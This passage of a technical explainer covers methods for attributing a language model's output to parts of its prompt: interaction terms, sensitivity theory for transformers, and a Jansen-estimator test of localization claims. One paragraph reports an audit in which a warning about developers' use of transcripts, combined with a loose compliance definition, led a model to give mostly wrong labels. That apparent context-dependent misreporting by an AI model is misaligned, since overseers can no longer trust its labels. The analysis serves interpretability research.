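Adding interactions among up to four examples raised the figures to 85% and 80%. In GPT-OSS-20B, these interactions explained only about four more points. Most of the remaining 20% probably comes from interactions that involve the instructions, because an instruction that has already pushed the score close to zero leaves the examples little room to lower it further. For example, the additive regression formula for GPT-OSS-20B starts at 3.32, subtracts 3.06 for the instruction "Pretend you're a math expert." and subtracts 0.75 for the wrong example "1+3=2". With both, it predicts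 a score of −0.48, but the score is a ratio of probabilities and can't be negative.

The formula is also wrong when the prompt is only the question. The true score is then 1 by definition, but the formula predicts 3.32 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.60 for Mistral-7B. This error barely affects R² because the bare question is one of 8,192 equally weighted cases, so an additive surrogate can explain three-quarters of the variance and still be off by a factor of three for a particular prompt.

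Many of the interactions among examples were redundancies. Wrong examples lowered the score in both models, but a second wrong example typically lowered it less than the first did. In the selected formulas, the interaction between two wrong examples was positive for 11 of 14 pairs for Mistral-7B and 7 of 9 pairs for GPT-OSS-20B.

The same approach can help explain misaligned behavior, and it can work even when one combination is missing. In the audit by Lynch and colleagues, the rate of wrong labels was 85.6% with both the warning about how developers would use the transcripts and the original definition of compliance, 27.8% without the warning, and 6.7% with the warning and a tighter definition. Let x be the rate without the warning and with the tighter definition. The interaction between the warning and the looser definition is then

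85.6 − 27.8 − 6.7 + x = 51.1 + x

percentage points. Since x can't be negative, the interaction is at least 51.1 points. The warning and the loose definition together produced far more wrong labels than their separate effects would.

If x is between 0 and 6.7% and all four combinations get equal weight, the definition accounts for 60% to 63% of the variance in the rates, the warning for 20% to 23%, and their interaction for 14% to 20%. The interaction's share looks modest because it is an average over all four combinations, but for the original prompt, the interaction is the main reason either of two edits would remove most of the wrong labels.

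### The same answer can come from different interactions

All these experiments keep the formatting of the prompt fixed. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. For each format, they masked words in the question and answer options and calculated interactions from the log-odds of the correct answer. They used the "all present" terms of the Möbius transform and similar terms that count when at least one word in a set is present.

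In one example, a model had to pick which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the prompt format made the model switch from the correct option to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed (from 0.62 to 0.61), but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

Across the questions, when changing the format changed the answer, about half of the large interactions reversed sign and only 3% to 7% stayed roughly the same. Most interactions were also unstable when the answer did not change. In the examples that Qin and colleagues examined individually, 60% to 80% of the large interactions reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

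The overall measure divides the change in each interaction by its average size in the two formats, then averages the results. Each result ranges from 0, if the interaction doesn't change, to 2, if it reverses sign or disappears. The most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27 and the least stable, Mistral-7B-v0.3, scored 1.75. A model would score 1.27 if every interaction grew or shrank by a factor of about 4.5 without reversing sign. Models with lower scores also gave more consistent answers.

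Four factors went along with greater stability:

- Fine-tuning on instructions or conversations made models more stable than their base versions.
- Larger models were more stable than smaller ones in the same series.
- Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were more stable than mixture-of-experts models, even with a similar number of active parameters.
- Adding solved examples to the prompt helped, and in most models the first example helped the most.

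All four mainly stabilized interactions among few words. Interactions among many words started out the least stable and improved the least. Qin and colleagues conclude that complex interactions are hard for models to stabilize.

However, the Möbius transform may cause part of this pattern, because its weights for larger sets of words are more sensitive to noise. Interactions among many words could therefore look less stable even if every output changed only slightly. Comparing Fourier coefficients between formats would be more informative.

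This objection doesn't apply to the example with "ANSWERS", because the answer itself changed. An explanation of one prompt may therefore not apply to a reformatted version, even if the model gives the same answer to both.

### Why transformers tend not to depend on everything at once

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and theory gives a reason to expect limits on how strongly a transformer's output depends on many inputs at once. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) studies functions of *n* inputs that are each +1 or −1, and measures their average sensitivity. For a yes/no function, this is the average number of inputs that could each change the answer alone, which is the same as the total influence in Friedgut's theorem.

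Their main theorem concerns what happens when someone changes a transformer's parameters slightly in a random direction. For a yes/no function and very long inputs, the average squared change in the output is at least about

(average sensitivity)/n,

provided the network is much wider than it is deep. The bound does not shrink as the change in the parameters gets smaller. For the functions discussed earlier, it gives:

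| Function | Average sensitivity | Lower bound for very long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of all inputs | n | 1 |
| Majority vote | about 0.8√n | 0 |
| First input only | 1 | 0 |

A squared change of 1 is as large as the error from always answering zero. A transformer that computes the exclusive-or of a long input therefore stops working after an arbitrarily small random change to its parameters, if the input is long enough. Training moves the parameters in small steps, so it is unlikely to reach such an isolated solution.

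In a transformer, attention takes a weighted average over all positions, so a single token in a long text typically has only a small effect on the average. Layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal values, can magnify a small difference into a large one. But when it magnifies very small differences, slight changes to the parameters alter the result drastically.

Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. As predicted, solutions for exclusive-or became more fragile as the input got longer, while those for a majority vote, the first input and the average of all inputs were far less fragile, and their fragility changed little with length. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on part of the data for random functions of ten bits. On the remaining inputs, the trained models behaved like functions with lower average sensitivity than the true ones.

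The theorem limits only functions whose average sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the input. A yes/no answer with a mean dimension of 5 in a prompt of 1,000 words has an average sensitivity of at most 5, so the bound is at most 0.005. The theorem doesn't rule out any of the interactions that SPEX can decode, because they are all small enough, and transformers learn the exclusive-or of a few inputs well. Low sensitivity also doesn't imply that a small part of the input accounts for the output. For example, no small part accounts for a majority vote, or for the mean of all inputs, which has an average sensitivity of only 1/*n*.

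Hahn and Rofin list further limits of their proof. It covers transformers that read the whole input at once and produce a single output, whereas most language models read from left to right and write many tokens. It applies to very long inputs but doesn't specify how long they must be. It also describes which solutions are fragile, but not the course of training.

Reasoning in steps is the most important exception for current models. If a transformer writes down the exclusive-or of the first two inputs, then of the first three, and so on, each new value depends only on the previous one and the next input, so the sensitivity of each step stays constant however long the input is. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, this removed nearly all of the fragility, even for inputs of about 300 bits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies other tasks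 whose sensitivity grows in proportion to length, including multiplication and finding a median.

A model that reasons in writing can give a final answer that depends on all parts of the prompt together, even though each token it writes depends on only a few others. If an investigator holds the written reasoning fixed, they will find that the answer depends mainly on the last step. They may find an interaction among all the parts if they instead mask parts of the prompt and let the model reason again. Kang and colleagues' question-answering experiments can't show which pattern is more common in reasoning models, because their prompts told a small model to keep its answers as short as possible.

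## How can a claim of localization be tested on a given prompt?

Suppose a developer claims that two sentences of a 12-sentence prompt explain the model's output. By the criterion given earlier, this means the other ten sentences have a total index of at most ε. An investigator can estimate that index directly by varying the ten sentences at random and measuring how much the output score changes.

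Before running the model, the investigator fixes the output score, the units, the replacement rule and the threshold ε. Here the score is the log-probability of the model's original answer and the units are sentences. A fair coin decides whether to keep or delete each sentence, and ε is 0.10. The test then has four steps:

1. Flip a coin for each of the 12 sentences and record the score of the resulting prompt.
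2. Leave the two named sentences as they are in that version, flip new coins for the other ten and record the new score.
3. Go back to the first version, leave the ten as they are, flip new coins for the two named sentences and record that score too.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with fresh coin flips, for example 500 times.

If the first version lacks a named sentence, step 2 also leaves it out. Keeping both named sentences in every run would test the narrower question of whether the pair is usually sufficient when present. About a quarter of the 500 repetitions start with both sentences, so the same data can also answer that question, though less precisely.

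The investigator should choose the two sentences before the test or check them on new runs. A 12-sentence prompt has 66 possible pairs, and the pair that does best on one set of runs probably does so partly by luck.

### Half the mean squared difference

Jansen (1999), in *Analysis of variance designs for model output*, gives a simple way to turn these scores into a total index. Let y_j be the score from step 1 in repetition *j*, and y_j′ the score from step 2. With *m* repetitions, the estimate for the ten unnamed sentences is

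T = [ (1/2m) × the sum over all *j* of (y_j − y_j′)² ] / V,

where V is the variance of the output score, also estimated from the runs.

As shown earlier, the mean squared difference between two such scores is twice the variance that the redrawn sentences cause. Half the mean squared difference is therefore an unbiased estimate of that variance, and dividing this estimate by V gives the sentences' estimated share of V.

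If the differences are normally distributed, the numerator has a standard error of √(2/m) times its own size, or 6.3% for m = 500 pairs. Halving this error takes four times as many pairs. It doesn't depend on the number of sentences, so 500 pairs give the same relative precision for a prompt of 1,000 sentences as for one of 12. Error in V adds to the uncertainty, and rare, large differences can make the estimate much less precise than the formula implies.

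The keep rate also affects precision. If each sentence has a 50% chance of staying, redrawing ten sentences almost never reproduces the old version. If the chance is 95%, 37% of the pairs consist of two identical prompts and contribute only zeros.

Using step 3 as well takes three runs per repetition, or 1,500 in total. Jansen also describes an alternating design that needs fewer runs because each run serves in two pairs. The investigator redraws the ten sentences, then the two, then the ten again, and so on, so that 1,001 runs give 500 differences of each kind. Neighboring differences share a run, so the standard error must account for their correlation.

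Testing several candidate sets takes more runs. According to *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025), estimating K indices from *n* repetitions takes (K + 1) × *n* runs. For all 66 pairs of sentences in a 12-sentence prompt, 500 repetitions would take 33,500 runs. But the prompt has only 4,096 on/off versions, so an investigator comparing many sets would do better to run every version and calculate the indices exactly. Random pairs are more useful when the prompt is longer or when many different texts can replace each sentence.

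### A constructed example with two outcomes

In this invented example, the log-probability rises by 4 when sentences 4 and 9 are both present, and each of the other ten sentences adds 0.25. The investigator sees only the scores.

The 500 pairs from steps 1 and 2 have a mean squared difference of 0.30, and the output variance is 3.2. The estimated total index of the ten unnamed sentences is half the mean squared difference divided by the variance, 0.15/3.2, or about 0.047. Its standard error is about 0.004, including the error in the variance, so a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.039 to 0.055. The claim passes because the whole interval is below 0.10. The true index is 0.0495.

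If the interval had included 0.10, the test would have been inconclusive. Distinguishing a true index of 0.09 from the threshold would take about 1,000 pairs.

Now suppose that each unnamed sentence adds 0.7 instead of 0.25. The exact indices for the two cases, with the standard error to expect from 500 pairs, are:

| | Each adds 0.25 | Each adds 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Total index of sentence 4 or sentence 9 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
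| Total index of each unnamed sentence | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Total index of the ten unnamed sentences together | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Standard error of that estimate | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| Total index of the two named sentences together | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Do the two sentences explain the output (ε = 0.10)? | yes | no |

The sentences an explanation omits have to be tested as a group, because a bar chart of the single-sentence indices would look convincing in both cases. In the second case, two sentences have indices of 0.47 and the other ten have indices of 0.03, well below the threshold, but an explanation that omits those ten leaves 29% of the variance unexplained.

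Step 3 helps show why the claim fails. The total index of the ten and the total index of the two together count every term of the variance decomposition once, except interactions between the two groups, which they count twice. Their sum minus 1 is therefore the share of the variance due to those interactions. In the second case it is 0.29 + 0.71 − 1 = 0, so the missing 29% comes from the unnamed sentences acting independently of the named ones, and the developer needs a longer list. If the 0.71 had been 0.95, interactions between the groups would have accounted for 24% of the variance, and the effect of the named sentences would have depended on the surrounding text.

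A passing result also rules out localizing the behavior to other sentences alone. If two sentences explain at least 90% of the variance, no set that leaves out both can explain more than 10%.

### Why the formula matters

Some of the many ways to estimate a total index from paired runs are poor. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* tested eight formulas on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs. For four of them, including Jansen's, the median correlation between the estimated and true rankings of the inputs was about 0.9. The other four had median correlations of about 0.35 or lower and sometimes produced indices below 0 or above 1.

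One of the weaker formulas, by Homma and Saltelli, multiplies the two scores of each pair instead of subtracting them, and then corrects for the square of the mean. It is inaccurate when the mean is far from zero, as it is for the log-probability of a long answer. Suppose the scores in the first case above average −40. By chance, the mean of the second runs typically differs from the mean of the first by about 0.025. The formula multiplies this difference by 40, which shifts the estimated index by about 0.3, six times its true value. Jansen's formula subtracts the scores, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the estimate.

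*Fast pick-freeze estimation of Sobol' sensitivity maps using basis expansions* (2024) adds that Jansen's numerator can't be negative and that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples. An investigator can also get an interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing 500 pairs with replacement from the 500 observed and recalculating the index each time. The two scores in each pair must stay together because they are related.

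### The Sobol attribution method

Fel and colleagues applied Jansen's formula to explain neural networks in 2021. They divided an image into an 11-by-11 grid and gave each of the 121 regions a random brightness between black and its original value. They estimated each region's total index by comparing images that differed only in that region. For *d* regions, the method needs two sets of N random masks plus N more for each region, or N × (d + 2) runs. They used N = 32, which required 3,936 runs.

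Their masks came from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the range of possible masks more evenly than independent draws. In Jansen's test on a product of two skewed inputs, a randomly scrambled sequence reduced the relative error of a main-effect variance from 55% to 29% for the same number of runs. This advantage depends on the function being reasonably smooth, but on/off masks create jumps. The draws in a quasi-random sequence also aren't independent, so the spread of the differences no longer gives a valid standard error. Jansen's remedy is to scramble the sequence several times and see how much the results vary.

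For text, Fel and colleagues rounded each mask value to keep or remove a word, which removed half of the words on average. They tested the scores on 1,000 film-review texts by deleting the highest-scoring words first, up to 20 per text, and tracking how well the classifier still did. Lower results are better:

| Method | BERT | A smaller recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 0.531 | 0.440 |
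| Total index, with the sign from removing the word alone | 0.598 | 0.461 |
| Total index | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Best gradient method | 0.682 | 0.529 |

The simplest method performed best. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the masks, which often removed the most important words. With masks that removed only about 5% of the words, the result for BERT improved to 0.527. Keeping more words suits this benchmark because the benchmark starts from the complete text. The sign probably helped because a total index is also high for words that count against the classifier's verdict, and deleting those words doesn't weaken the verdict.

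With 32 pairs per index, the normal formula gives a standard error of 25%. That can be precise enough to find the most important regions of an image, but not to decide whether an index is below a threshold.

*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library for classifiers and text generators that includes the method as one of four perturbation methods. According to the library's documentation page, *Sobol Attribution*, users can choose tokens, words or sentences as units, first-order or total indices, and one of three sampling schemes. The default is 32 perturbations. The output is one score per unit, so someone testing a claim about two sentences still has to estimate the index of the remaining sentences as a group. SALib, a general package for sensitivity analysis, allows groups of inputs.

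Others have applied the indices to things other than words. *COCKATIEL* (2023) masks concepts, which are patterns found in a text classifier's internal activity, and ranks them by total index. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports first-order indices for facts about applicants in a simulated admissions task. When the models had no information on gender or race, grades had an index of 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.50 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.63 in Ministral-8B, and none of the other three facts exceeded 0.07. Grades were the best single predictor of the models' decisions, but a claim that grades explain the decisions would fail the test above for all three models, because grades alone leave 37% to 59% of the variance unexplained.

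### Swapping and deleting give different answers

A result for one replacement rule doesn't carry over to another. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) measured how much the choice of rule can change results inside a transformer. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Guo and colleagues replaced the output of one block at a time, either with zeros or with the same block's output for a similar prompt. They scored each prompt by how strongly the model preferred the right answer to a wrong one, and used 500 pairs of prompts per task.

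For each kind of replacement, they calculated

(mean squared change in the score) / (2 × variance of the score across prompts).

This formula resembles Jansen's, but it compares the original run with an altered one instead of comparing two random draws. Replacement values of zero, in particular, aren't a draw from the block's normal outputs. The result can therefore exceed 1, which a true total index can't. Guo and colleagues treat values above 1 as a warning that the replacement has pushed the model into an unnatural state or that the estimate is unstable.

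In GPT-2 small, the first feed-forward block ranked first of 24 blocks in importance for recalling facts when its output was replaced with its output from another prompt, but only ninth in a standard test that zeroed its output. Wrong information did more damage than no information, with a swap index 2.31 times the zero index. For example, the model completed "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" correctly until it received this block's output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in", which dropped the right answer from first place to 95th.

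The choice of replacement prompt mattered too. The index of this block was 0.214 when the replacement prompt differed in both subject and kind of fact, but 0.081 when it differed only in subject. In a later attention block, keeping the subject the same reduced the index from 0.067 to 0.014. In a second task, which required picking the right name, zeroing the first feed-forward block did more harm than swapping it.

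GPT-2 small is a very old model, and all the tasks required a single token as the answer, so the particular blocks may not matter in current models. The comparison is still relevant to prompts. Ten named sentences may pass the test when a coin flip decides whether to delete each of the other sentences, but fail when the others are replaced, because only a replacement can contradict the named sentences. An investigator who cares about both kinds of edit has to run the test once with each.

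### Separating chance from the effect of the input

The log-probability of a fixed answer has no sampling noise. If the score comes from newly sampled answers instead, Jansen's formula counts chance differences between those answers as an effect of the unnamed sentences.

*Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models* (2020) describes two ways to handle randomness in a model. An analyst can average it out first, for example by sampling 20 answers to each prompt and using their mean score, or treat it as one more input. Kotlyarov and Prikhodko (2018), in *Calibration of Sobol indices estimates in case of noisy output*, take the second approach. They add a dummy input that has no effect, so any change in the output when it "varies" must be noise. With prompts, this means running the same masked prompt twice. If T_raw is the index from the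 usual pairs and T_noise the index from the repeated runs, the corrected index is

T = (T_raw − T_noise) / (1 − T_noise).

Suppose the ten unnamed sentences have a raw index of 0.24, which fails the test. If the noise index is 0.20, the corrected value is 0.04/0.80 = 0.05, and most of the apparent effect was chance. But the correction makes the estimate less precise, because it subtracts one uncertain number from another. With 500 separate pairs for each index, the standard error is about 0.025 instead of 0.004, so the confidence interval reaches the threshold of 0.10 and the investigator needs more runs.

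Kotlyarov and Prikhodko assume that the noise adds a random amount to the output, multiplies it by a random factor, or both, and that neither the amount nor the factor depends on the input. Sampled yes/no answers don't fit this assumption, since their noise is greatest when "yes" and "no" are equally likely and shrinks as either becomes more likely. The formula is still correct for each prompt's average score, because the raw index and the noise index contain the same average amount of noise. The repeated runs must use the random masked prompts, because rerunning only the original prompt would measure the wrong noise level.

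### Combinations that the test never draws

An index is an average, so a combination that has a large effect but rarely occurs may change it very little. In the first case of the example, suppose that removing all ten unnamed sentences also makes the model give a completely different answer, which lowers the score by another 5. Fair coins produce this combination once in 1,024 prompts on average. It adds only about 1% to the variance, and there is a 38% chance that none of the 1,000 prompts in steps 1 and 2 contains it. The claim would pass, even though the model would give the wrong answer if only the two named sentences were kept.

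Rare behavior causes a similar problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of masked prompts, and the two runs agree on whether it does in all 500 pairs tested. The estimated index is then zero. But if the runs disagreed in 0.6% of all possible pairs, a sample of 500 would still have a 5% chance of containing no disagreement. Since the variance of the behavior is only 0.0099, a disagreement rate of 0.6% corresponds to an index of 0.30. An investigator would need about 1,500 pairs without a disagreement to rule out an index above 0.10.

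The investigator should deliberately run the most relevant combinations: the complete prompt, the named sentences alone, the prompt without them, and any edit the developer plans to make. Running more random pairs is an inefficient way to find a particular combination.
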